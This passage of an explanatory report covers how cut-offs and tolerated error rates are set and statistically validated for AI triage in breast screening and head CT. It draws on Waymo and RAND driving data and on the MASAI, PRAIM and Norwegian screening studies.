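Even the gross rate can understate the effect of raising the cut-off. Between cut-offs of 0.05 and 0.20, it rises by a factor of 2.2, but the number of cancers among the cleared cases rises more than fourfold because twice as many cases are cleared. The thyroid study therefore also reports "generalized risk", which divides the machine's mistakes by all cases, including those it deferred. For Mirai, that figure rises from 0.04% to 0.20%.

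### The price of the next reading saved

Raising the cut-off from 0.05 to 0.20 saves another 44,093 readings and misses another 111 cancers that radiologists had caught, or one for every 397 readings saved. The average miss rate over everything cleared at 0.20 is lower, at one for every 604. Smaller steps show how quickly the miss rate rises with the cut-off.

| Cut-off raised | Further readings saved | Further catchable cancers missed | Readings saved per cancer |
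|---|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 0.05 | 41,127 | 30 | 1,371 |
| From 0.05 to 0.10 | 22,800 | 45 | 507 |
| From 0.10 to 0.20 | 21,293 | 66 | 323 |
| From 0.20 to 0.30 | 10,859 | 64 | 170 |

If a department would not accept one more missed cancer to save 323 readings, it should stop at 0.10 or below, even if the average at 0.20 seems acceptable.

Besides saving radiologists' time, the software would have spared some women unnecessary tests. Radiologists had recalled 9,176 women who turned out not to have cancer. A cut-off of 0.05 would have avoided 2,444 of these recalls, and a cut-off of 0.20 would have avoided 5,803. The higher cut-off would therefore have avoided 3,359 more needless recalls but missed 111 more cancers, which is about 30 avoided recalls for each additional missed cancer.

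If a needless recall counts as five readings, as in the earlier examples, the saving rises from 397 to 549 readings per missed cancer. A hospital that considers a missed cancer worse than 549 extra readings should prefer 0.05 to 0.20. Under the American estimate, a missed cancer is as bad as 162 needless recalls, or 810 readings, which would favour 0.05. This assumes that radiologists would recall no more of the remaining women than before. Bernstein and colleagues warn that radiologists might recall more if they know the software has already selected those women.

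### Could automation miss no extra cancers?

Saving 36% of readings without missing more cancers overall depends on a hypothetical 30% gain in what radiologists catch. Based on the published counts, the gain needed at each cut-off is the number of cancers that radiologists caught but the software would clear, divided by the number that radiologists missed among the remaining exams.

| Cut-off | Readings saved | Caught cancers now cleared | Missed cancers still to be read | Gain needed to break even |
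|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10% | 2 | 147 | 1% |
| 0.03 | 21% | 11 | 142 | 8% |
| 0.05 | 36% | 30 | 129 | 23% |
| 0.07 | 46% | 46 | 112 | 41% |
| 0.09 | 53% | 65 | 104 | 63% |
| 0.11 | 59% | 84 | 97 | 87% |
| 0.12 | 61% | 93 | 91 | Impossible |

With Mirai and these women, no improvement in reading could make up for automating more than about 60% of the work. At a cut-off of 0.20, the programme would still find 75 fewer cancers even if radiologists never missed another one. Automating a fifth of the readings requires a gain of only 8%, which seems much more plausible. Bernstein and colleagues point out that the gain may also change with the cut-off, so a hospital could not measure it at one cut-off and apply it at another.

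The counts are limited to one institution and to women who had at least 12 months of follow-up there. If everyone missed a woman's cancer and it came to light after 14 months, she counts as healthy, so the gross rates are probably too low. The net rates should be less affected, because they count only cancers in women whom radiologists had recalled. The researchers also chose the cut-offs using the same mammograms they reported results on, and a cut-off usually does a little worse on new cases. Some radiologists had three-dimensional images, while Mirai scored only the two-dimensional ones, so the comparison may favour the radiologists.

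### When the average hides a group

Bernstein and colleagues did not break their results down by age or breast density, and an acceptable average can hide poor performance in one group. In the fictional programme, the cut-off of 10 cleared 5,956 women, 4 of whom had cancer. That is 1 in 1,489, which is within the board's limit of 1 in 1,000. Suppose that 1,200 of the cleared women have dense breasts, in which tumours are harder to see, and that 3 of the 4 cancers are theirs. Their rate would be 1 in 400, two and a half times the board's limit, compared with 1 in 4,756 for everyone else.

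It is unclear whether real software treats dense breasts this way. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a systematic review, describes a study of 9,581 mammograms in which the software would have cleared 7 cancers, 6 of them in women with dense breasts. But *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*, which covers 306,839 British mammograms, reports that the software flagged 41.2% of interval cancers, which are those diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one was due. The rate ranged from 33.3% to 46.8% depending on the centre and on the woman's age, breast density and ethnicity, and it was highest for women with dense breasts. There were only 379 interval cancers, so the differences between groups may partly be chance.

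A high overall ranking score doesn't guarantee a low error rate for every group of patients either. *KAISEN* (2026) cites work by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues on chest X-ray software that missed disease most often in patients who belonged to more than one minority group, even when its overall score for telling sick from healthy patients was above 0.90, where 1 is perfect.

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested deferral on five collections of images and text and found that it often helps such groups less than others, even though one might expect the software to be less sure about the cases it gets wrong. Average accuracy rose on all five as the software deferred more. In a task comparing pairs of sentences, deferring half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the group with the worst results, but from 77% to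 95% for the group with the next worst. On a set of celebrity photographs, accuracy for the worst-off group fell.

Their chest X-ray example shows how this can happen. The software had to detect fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat this with a chest drain, which is visible on the X-ray, so software can learn to detect the drain instead of the fluid. It may then confidently miss the fluid in patients who have no drain. These patients may not have been diagnosed or treated yet, and deferral based on confidence will not send them to a doctor. In this group, deferring more cases sometimes raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it.

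Jones and colleagues had more success when they used a training method that pushes a model towards similar accuracy in every group before it defers any cases. Deferral then improved accuracy for each group. The method requires developers to know which group each training case belongs to, so for chest drains, someone has to record whether each patient had one.

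## How much data does it take to show that an error rate holds?

An error rate measured on past cases is only an estimate. Mirai's false omission rate of 0.12% at the lower cut-off comes from 49 cancers among 41,127 cleared mammograms, and another 41,127 mammograms would probably have produced a different count. A hospital needs to know how high the true rate could plausibly be before it lets software clear patients. The calculation is simplest when the software has made no mistakes.

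### The rule of three

Suppose software clears 3,000 mammograms and follow-up finds no cancer in any of the women. The observed false omission rate is zero, but the true rate could still be 1 in 5,000, or even 1 in 2,000, because a sample of this size can contain no missed cancers by chance.

If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* cleared women are all free of cancer is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

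(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is very close to −*p*. The bound is therefore about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. About 3,000 cleared cases without a miss support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the false omission rate is below 0.1%. If the true rate were 0.1% or higher, that many cases without a miss would occur at most one time in 20.

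Only cancer cases count as evidence for a claim about sensitivity. To support a sensitivity of 99%, the software must flag 299 cancers without missing one. At Mirai's prevalence of 0.76%, a programme would have to screen about 39,000 women to find that many.

The claim about cleared cases seems to need much less data, since software that clears 60% of mammograms would reach 3,000 cleared cases after screening 5,000 women. But it is also a weaker claim, because those 5,000 women would include about 38 cancers, and flagging all 38 would only support a sensitivity of at least 92%.

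Each miss raises the number of cases needed to support the same limit of 0.1%.

| Cancers among the cleared cases | Cleared cases needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,500 |
| 10 | 17,000 |

Software that meets the limit can easily fail a small test. In the fictional programme, the cut-off of 10 had a true rate of 1 in 1,489, within the board's limit of 1 in 1,000. At that rate, it would have only a 13% chance of passing a test that requires no cancers among 3,000 cleared women. The programme would need roughly 50,000 cleared cases to have a four-in-five chance of showing that the cut-off meets the limit. Software with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 would pass the 3,000-case test about three times in four.

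In breast screening, researchers also have to follow every cleared woman for a year or more to see whether a missed cancer appears. This follow-up may cost more than running the software.

### Why the cut-off must come first

The rule of three assumes that someone fixed the cut-off before looking at the results. Kim and colleagues used the results to set their zero-miss cut-off. Even if they had fixed it in advance, the 167 cases that one of their systems cleared would have shown only that the false omission rate was below 1.8%.

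Trying several versions and reporting the best one causes the same problem. If 20 programs each have a true false omission rate of 0.1%, and each is tested on its own 3,000 cleared cases, each has a 5% chance of showing no misses. The chance that at least one of them looks safe in this way is 64%. Trying 20 cut-offs on the same scans would raise the chance by less, because their results overlap, but it would still make the best result look safer than it is.

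A hospital can avoid this by choosing the cut-off on one set of cases and testing it once on another. Verified cases are scarce, so statisticians have developed methods that use one set for both and correct for having tried many cut-offs.

Geifman and El-Yaniv built theirs on the binomial distribution. Suppose the software decides *m* cases at some cut-off and gets *k* of them wrong. The upper bound *b* on its true error rate is the solution of

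Σ (from *j* = 0 to *k*) C(*m*, *j*) *b*ʲ (1 − *b*)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ

The left side is the chance of *k* or fewer mistakes if the true error rate were *b*, and δ is the accepted risk that the bound is wrong, such as 5%. With no mistakes, the equation reduces to the one behind the rule of three.

The method sorts the cases by confidence and tries a cut-off in the middle. If the upper bound on the error rate is below the tolerated rate, it tries a looser cut-off, and otherwise a stricter one, halving the range each time. With 8,000 scans the search takes 13 steps. Each step is another chance for a cut-off to pass by luck, so the method divides δ, the allowed probability that the bound is wrong, by 13. For a tolerated rate of 0.1% at 95% confidence, this raises the number of error-free cases needed from about 3,000 to about 5,600.

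They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with a tolerated error rate of 1% and 99.9% confidence. On the roughly 5,000 photographs used to choose the cut-off, the classifier got 0.79% of its decisions wrong. On the other 5,000, it made a decision on 78.6% and got 0.92% of those wrong. The error rate was higher on the second set, so the margin between 0.79% and 1% was needed. The real confidence may be a little below 99.9%, because the proof assumes the cut-offs are fixed in advance, but the search chooses each one based on the previous result.

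Learn Then Test, which Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and colleagues published in 2021, can avoid this problem by fixing the list of cut-offs in advance. In one version, the analyst starts with the strictest cut-off and moves to looser ones until the upper bound exceeds the tolerance, then keeps the last cut-off that passed. This can produce an unsafe cut-off only if the first unsafe one on the list passes by mistake. The probability of that is at most δ, so the analyst doesn't need to divide δ by the number of steps. The first cut-off must still clear enough cases to pass, which is at least 3,000 for a limit of 0.1%.

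### An average or a high probability

Both of those methods give a high-probability bound, meaning that the chosen cut-off has a true error rate within the tolerance in at least, say, 95% of possible samples. Conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee, that the average error rate over all the samples a hospital might have drawn is within the tolerance.

It works by adding one imaginary mistake to the count. The method picks the loosest setting at which

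(mistakes in the sample + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ tolerated rate

Suppose a hospital wants to miss cancer in no more than 0.1% of the women it screens, and has 5,000 verified cases. Conformal risk control allows a cut-off that misses up to four cancers in the sample, while a 95% upper bound allows only one. If the sample contains no misses, conformal risk control needs 999 cases, about a third of the 3,000 that the rule of three requires.

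Each hospital sets its cut-off from the one sample it has. If that sample happened to contain unusually easy cancers, the hospital's patients face an error rate above the limit, and lower rates at other hospitals don't help them. A company that supplies software to hundreds of hospitals might still reasonably care about the average error rate across them.

The original conformal risk control method also requires that a stricter setting never makes the error measure worse. Missed cancers as a share of all women screened meet this condition. But a stricter setting can make selective risk worse, as the ten-scan example showed, and the method can then fail badly. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the guarantee to measures that don't meet this condition by tightening the tolerance by the amount the result changes when one case is left out of the sample.

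He compared three procedures on ImageNet, repeating the test on 100 resamplings of the data. Each procedure used 1,000 photographs to choose a cut-off so that the classifier would be right on 90% of the photographs it decided. Uncorrected conformal risk control averaged very slightly below 90% accuracy, and the corrected version slightly above. Learn Then Test, set to 90% confidence, was much more cautious and decided fewer photographs, and its results varied more from sample to sample. Averaging close to the target counts as success for conformal risk control, but it implies that some samples gave a cut-off that missed the target.

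The correction was 0.6 percentage points, which hardly matters when the tolerance is 10%. But it is six times a tolerance of 0.1%, so a rule-out scheme with that tolerance would need a much larger sample to reduce it. Angelopoulos estimated the correction by resampling the same data but did not prove that this estimate is reliable, leaving that to later work.

### Conformal triage on head scans

All these methods assume that the verified cases resemble the future ones. The formal term is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely.

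In *Conformal Triage for Medical Imaging AI Deployment*, a study at Massachusetts General Hospital, Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues took existing software that detects bleeding and other serious abnormalities on head CT scans. They used Learn Then Test to set two cut-offs that sorted patients into high-risk, low-risk and uncertain groups. They wanted at least 90% of the high-risk group to have an abnormality and at least 95% of the low-risk group to have none.

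The researchers calibrated the cut-offs on 3,000 of 9,122 scans. If the software had to decide every scan while keeping true negatives at 95% of the low-risk group, it would have raised 233 false alarms, 45% of all its alarms. When it could label scans uncertain, the researchers report 8 false alarms, or 5% of all alarms. They put the share of uncertain scans at 14%, although their detailed results for the same targets show about 5%.

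On the remaining scans from the same collection, 94.7% of the low-risk group had no abnormality, just under the 95% target. On a separate collection of 827 scans from the same hospital, the figure was 89.3%, so about one low-risk patient in nine had an abnormality, compared with a tolerance of one in 20.

Angelopoulos and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to the labels. For the larger collection, a program extracted the diagnoses from routine radiology reports, and a neuroradiologist then checked the results. For the 827 scans, a neuroradiologist with over 30 years' experience closely examined the scans themselves, and probably found abnormalities that the routine reports had missed. If so, the labels used for calibration marked some sick patients as healthy.

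The hospital's older method was no more consistent across the two collections. A neuroradiologist had hand-designed a rule that classified a scan as high-risk if at least three of its slices scored 0.9 or more. In the carefully labelled collection, 92% of the patients it classified as high-risk had an abnormality, compared with only 70% in the larger one.

The retinal software that Sourav and colleagues tested missed its accuracy target on outside collections, and more data from the original source would not have helped. A guarantee also stops holding if the patients or scanners change after launch. The usual response to a change of population is to recalibrate on local cases.

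These bounds cover only the average, so each group of patients needs its own test. To show a rate below 0.1% for women with dense breasts, a programme needs about 3,000 cleared cases from that group with no misses. In the fictional programme, these women made up a fifth of cleared cases, so it would need about 15,000 cleared cases in all.

### Thirty million hours without a death

For driving, hours or miles replace the number of cases. If deaths occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of no deaths in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*), which falls to 5% when λ*T* is about 3. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than the European Commission's indicative rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, a fleet must drive about 30 million hours without a death. A thousand cars driving ten hours a day would take just over eight years, and engineers would surely change the software many times before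 then.

Kalra and Paddock made this argument in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for RAND, an American research institute. The United States then had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the zero-failure formula, driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no worse than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years.

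At the time, Google's fleet of 55 cars had covered about 1.3 million miles in six years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving before they put cars on sale. That still holds for a new company. But Google's project became the robotaxi company Waymo, which put its cars into public service without that proof and has since accumulated the necessary miles by carrying customers.

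### What Waymo's mileage can settle

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, about the distance in RAND's example. The company compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
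| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Chance can't explain differences this large. At the benchmark rate, human drivers would have had 58 crashes with a serious injury or death over the same distance, while Waymo's cars had three. For three events, the binomial method gives an upper bound of just under eight, still 87% below the benchmark. The count of three could be slightly low, because Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and leaves out cases where it hasn't obtained a report. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% less frequent than the benchmark, and crashes that injured cyclists were 86% less frequent.

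Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistical comparison of fatal crashes, and it does not list them separately. Even a record with no deaths over 271.3 million miles would only show that the death rate is below 1.10 per 100 million miles, which is slightly above RAND's human figure. The total mileage needed depends on how safe the cars are. If their death rate is a fifth of the human rate, roughly in line with their injury record, about 580 million miles would give an 87% chance of showing that they are safer. If it is half the human rate, even an 80% chance would take about 1.8 billion miles.

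The data are also inconclusive for rarer kinds of crash. Waymo's cars had nine head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, compared with an expected 13, but chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The comparison excludes freeways, where the company has driven few miles, and none of the cities gets much snow.

The total also pools every version of the software that has driven without a human, so a new release could be worse than its predecessors for many millions of miles before the combined rate showed it. The company relies on separate internal criteria to approve each release.

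### Which human drivers?

With this many miles, the choice of human benchmark matters more than sampling error. Driverless-car companies have had to report even trivial contacts, while human drivers often don't report real crashes. Waymo cites a federal estimate that about 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police, and raises its injury benchmark to account for them.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) took another approach in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. They read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for only 22%. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles.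 The rate for human drivers was 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, the rate was 3% higher than for humans, but that figure is based on just two crashes.

The two analyses agree closely on injury crashes overall, with reductions of 81% and 82%, but they use very different human crash rates. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. Allowing for unreported crashes would raise the lower figure only to about 1.9. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from geography. The IIHS researchers used the whole urban area, while Waymo used the county and gave more weight to the streets where its cars drive most, which tend to be denser and more dangerous. That adjustment seems fair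 for a taxi service, but it should be examined because it raises the estimated reduction in San Francisco from 76% to 90%.

Empty cars also make the injury figures harder to interpret. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that the IIHS researchers counted had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by about as much as crashes with injuries.

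A more basic disagreement is over whether to use the average driver as the benchmark, since that average includes the crashes of people who were drunk or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues point out that beating it does not make a car "safe", and that comparing the car with how well a person could drive is equally legitimate. The crash rate of sober, attentive drivers cannot be calculated directly, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

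Comparing Waymo only with sober, attentive and rested drivers would probably not reverse the result for injuries. According to figures cited by Kalra and Paddock, alcohol, distraction and fatigue played a part in at most 54% of fatal crashes. Without those crashes, the human death rate would fall by about half. Injury crashes may have a different mix of causes, but these factors would have to account for more than four-fifths of them to cancel Waymo's advantage. For deaths, the stricter benchmark would require more driving. A fleet would have to drive 550 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is less than half the human average.

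## How have breast-screening programmes set their thresholds?

In most European screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, a practice called double reading. If either suspects cancer, they usually discuss the case with colleagues at a consensus meeting, or ask a third radiologist to arbitrate, before recalling the woman. Radiologists spend most of this effort on healthy women. Programmes that are short of staff have looked for software to take over some of the work, and the threshold they need depends on which part they hand over.

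### From marking images to recalling women

Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, reviewed 13 studies covering 1.03 million examinations, most of them simulations on past mammograms. The studies used software in five main ways, listed here from the least autonomous to the most:

- The software marks suspicious areas, and radiologists make every decision.
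- The software replaces one of the two radiologists, and people settle any disagreement.
- The software decides how many radiologists read each mammogram.
- The software clears low-scoring mammograms that nobody has read.
- The software also recalls the highest-scoring women directly, so radiologists read only the mammograms in between.

When software replaces one of two radiologists, the result depends on how disagreements between the software and the remaining radiologist are resolved. In a German simulation of 17,884 examinations, a woman was recalled if either the software or the radiologist flagged her examination as suspicious. Under this rule, the software and radiologist together found the same 115 cancers as two radiologists had, but recalls could have risen from 2,390 to 4,551.

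In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 55,581 women, two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the software's score. A score of 53.4 or more counted as suspicious, and disagreements went to a consensus meeting. The software and one radiologist found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for the two radiologists, with slightly fewer recalls (1,556 against 1,629) and 21% fewer cases sent to consensus. Using the software alongside both radiologists found about 269 cancers but raised the number of consensus cases by 38%.

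### Where the cut-offs came from

Sossavi and colleagues recorded how each study arrived at its cut-off.

| Origin of the cut-off | Studies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No cut-off needed | 2 | Radiologists see marks and scores, and decide for themselves |
| Manufacturer's default | 3 | Two radiologists read mammograms that score 10 out of 10 |
| Fixed beforehand on outside data | 4 | ScreenTrustCAD's score of 53.4 |
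| Fixed on internal validation data | 1 | A German simulation with separate cut-offs for clearing and recall |
| Chosen to hit a target | 2 | Clear about half of all examinations |
| Tuned afterwards on the test cases | 1 | A Turkish simulation that used Youden's J |

In the Turkish simulation, detection rose from 3.69 to 5.43 cancers per 1,000 examinations. This probably overstates the gain, because the researchers chose the cut-off using the same mammograms on which they measured detection.

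But a cut-off's origin is little guide to how much error anyone agreed to accept. A Danish simulation of 257,671 examinations took two cut-offs from outside data. A cut-off of 9.57 out of 10 matched the radiologists' sensitivity, and 9.71 matched their specificity. Choosing between them also meant deciding how many false alarms to accept for each extra cancer found. When the software replaced one radiologist, the lower cut-off found about 100 more cancers than the higher one and led to about 1,700 more recalls, or roughly 15 false alarms for each extra cancer. The Dutch programme's recall rate implies that finding a cancer is worth at least 18 false alarms, so by that standard the lower cut-off was better.

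In an American simulation, researchers wanted the software to miss none of the cancers that radiologists had caught. They set the cut-off at the lowest score that any such cancer had received in a validation set. The software then cleared only 19% of 26,540 other examinations and still missed one cancer out of 173.

### One cut-off for clearing and another for recall

In 2022, Christian Leibig and colleagues published a German simulation of screening with two cut-offs. The software cleared everyone who scored below the lower cut-off and recalled everyone who scored above the upper one, and a radiologist read the rest. The researchers set the lower cut-off so that 97% of cancers in the validation data scored above it, and the upper one so that 98% of healthy women scored below it.

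If those rates held in a programme that screened 10,000 women, 60 of them with cancer, the software would clear about two women with cancer and directly recall about 200 healthy women, many of whom the radiologist might have recalled anyway. The upper cut-off can also catch cancers that the radiologist would overlook, which may make up for the cancers the software clears.

A simulation compared a radiologist reading all 82,851 examinations with a combination of AI and a radiologist, in which the radiologist did not read 63% of them. The radiologist alone found 2,439 cancers, and the combination found 2,508 with 8% fewer recalls. However, 3% of the examinations showed cancer, several times the usual share, and Sossavi and colleagues rated the selection of cases as being at high risk of bias. The comparison also used a single radiologist, although German programmes use two.

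Andreas Lauritzen and colleagues tested a similar scheme on 114,421 Danish examinations, using Transpara, a commercial program that scores mammograms up to 10. The software cleared every examination that scored below 5 and recalled every woman who scored above 9.989, and two radiologists read the rest. The researchers had chosen both thresholds using a separate group of women.

This scheme found 779 cancers, 12 fewer than double reading, and avoided 529 needless recalls, or 44 for each additional cancer missed. It also left 63% of examinations unread, which saved about 12,000 readings per additional cancer missed. If a missed cancer is as bad as 162 needless recalls, as an American estimate has it, the trade is worthwhile if a needless recall is no worse than about 100 readings.

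### What the pooled results can show

Sossavi and colleagues combined the 13 studies by workflow. In their results, a ratio of 1 means no change from ordinary reading. "Triage" covers every scheme in which the score decides how many people read a mammogram, including schemes where that number can be zero.

| Workflow | Cancers found, ratio (95% CI) | Recalls, ratio (95% CI) | Initial readings |
|---|---|---|---|
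| Triage | 1.02 (0.98–1.07) | 0.89 (0.82–0.96) | Mostly 44–70% fewer |
| Software replaces one reader | 0.98 (0.92–1.05) | 1.12 (0.90–1.39) | Usually 50% fewer |
| Software marks images | 1.31 (0.90–1.91) | 0.97 (0.72–1.31) | No change |

The detection ratio for triage, which looks like the best option, is close to 1 partly by design. The reviewers note that each triage study set its threshold to preserve the programme's existing sensitivity. The result therefore shows that researchers could hit that target, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen in a programme that borrowed their cut-off. The pooled figure also combines schemes in which somebody reads every mammogram with schemes in which most go unread.

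Only seven of the 13 studies checked cancer registries for women whose screens had been negative. The other six counted cancers found at screening, so they could not show how many cancers were later found in women who had been cleared.

When software replaces a reader, it may shift work to arbitration. In an Australian simulation of 108,970 examinations, a cut-off chosen to flag about 4% of women halved the number of initial readings but quadrupled the number of cases needing arbitration. With a stricter cut-off, the number of arbitration cases roughly doubled.

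### MASAI, where one person or two read each mammogram

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish trial. It was the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading, and later excluded 19 of them.

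In the AI group, Transpara gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists also saw the software's marks on mammograms that scored 8 or higher. The cut-off for a second reader was the manufacturer's default. Because the scores were designed to split examinations into tenths, this cut-off was a decision about workload, which meant that about 90% of mammograms would get one reader. Radiologists' screen reading fell by 44%.

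| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which appear between screens. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), a difference that chance could easily explain. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gain in sensitivity (p = 0.031), which appeared across age groups and levels of breast density. In women with extremely dense breasts, sensitivity was 71.1% with AI and 60% without, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

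A radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, so a person could still notice a cancer that the software had given a score of 4. The trial therefore tested a cut-off for using one reader instead of two, and its results do not show that software can safely clear women without a radiologist.

### A non-inferiority margin is an error tolerance

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is at worst only slightly worse than the old one. Researchers have to define "slightly worse" in advance by setting a limit, called the margin. MASAI's margin was 20%, so AI-supported reading would pass if the upper end of the confidence interval for the ratio was below 1.20. The upper end was 1.18, so AI-supported reading passed.

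A 20% margin allows 2.11 interval cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 in the double-reading group, or about one more for every 2,800 women screened. The margin is as much a tolerated error rate as the fictional board's limit of 1 cancer per 1,000 cleared women, although a reader of the trial could easily mistake it for a statistical detail.

MASAI only narrowly showed non-inferiority. By the usual approximation, two more interval cancers in the AI group, 84 instead of 82, would have raised the upper end of the confidence interval to 1.21, and the trial would have failed. It passed because the AI group did somewhat better than the double-reading group. If the two methods had been equally good, a trial of this size would have had less than a one-in-four chance of passing. A trial with a stricter margin would have needed far more women.

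The trial also set a safety limit for its early results, which required the AI group's detection rate to be above 3 cancers per 1,000 women. The researchers set this limit because they thought detection might fall when most mammograms had only one reader (Medical Xpress, 2023). Double reading found 5.1 per 1,000 in that analysis, so the limit would have allowed a drop of about 40%. AI-supported reading found 6.1 per 1,000, so it would also have met a limit that allowed no drop.

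### PRAIM: a tag that says "normal"

The German PRAIM study tested paired cut-offs in everyday screening, but radiologists still made the decisions. It followed 461,818 women at 12 sites and was reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025). The software, Vara, tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal. If a radiologist judged one of the most suspicious examinations to be clear, a "safety net" alert prompted them to look again.

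The study team used older German data to set cut-offs that would tag about 60% of examinations as normal and trigger the safety net for about 1.5%. In practice, the software tagged 56.7% as normal and triggered the safety net for 1.5%. Both targets were for workload, and the error rate resulted from them.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with the software and 38.3 without it. The study's margins had allowed for up to 10% fewer detected cancers or 10% more recalls.

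The adjustment matters a great deal because radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the software. Some used the AI viewer for examinations tagged as normal and their usual viewer for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their analysis plan to correct for this. Before the correction, the AI group had 0.4 more cancers detected and 6 more recalls per 1,000 women. The researchers' checks support their method, but a randomised trial would not have needed this correction.

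Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, the safety net led to the diagnosis of 204 cancers that would otherwise have gone undetected. Radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations tagged as normal. If nobody had read those examinations, the programme would have missed the 20 cancers, but it would have saved about 310,000 readings, or some 15,000 per missed cancer, and avoided nearly 1,900 false alarms. When Eisemann and colleagues modelled this version, detection was still 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls were 15% lower.

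That calculation leaves out cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed, because the study followed some women for only 200 days. The 20 may also be too low. Radiologists in the control group, who did not see the tag, found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the software had rated normal, a rate almost twice as high. The groups were not randomly assigned, so other differences could account for this, but radiologists may well look less carefully at an image already tagged as normal. They spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged as normal, compared with 30 on those with neither a tag nor an alert.

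The safety net showed an alert for 2,233 examinations that a radiologist had judged clear, and 541 of these alerts led to a recall. If the software had recalled all of these women itself, up to 1,692 more would have gone for tests. Some of them may have had cancers that the radiologists wrongly dismissed, and only longer follow-up can show how many.

### A million Norwegian mammograms

Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, applied a later version of Vara to Norwegian examinations from 2004 to 2021. Radiologists had found 5,977 cancers at screening, and another 1,812 had appeared as interval cancers. The researchers counted how many cancers of each type the software would have cleared at four automation rates. The last column, calculated from their counts, shows how many more examinations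 each increase in the rate would have cleared for every additional screen-detected cancer missed.

| Share cleared | Cancers found by radiologists | Interval cancers | Further examinations cleared per further cancer lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21 | 342 | 24,200 |
| 70% | 107 | 625 | 2,370 |
| 80% | 200 | 838 | 1,090 |
| 90% | 423 | 1,116 | 460 |

Automating the first half of the work adds few missed cancers, but the number then rises steeply, as it did in the Mirai simulation. Automating 70% would lower the sensitivity of the whole programme only from 76.7% to 75.3%, but a woman cleared by the software would have about a 1 in 970 chance of cancer, counting interval cancers. The fictional board, with its limit of 1 in 1,000, would have to reject this setting but could accept 50%, where the chance is 1 in 1,400.

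The software missed 107 cancers at the 70% setting, including 12 that both radiologists had given at least an intermediate rating of suspicion.

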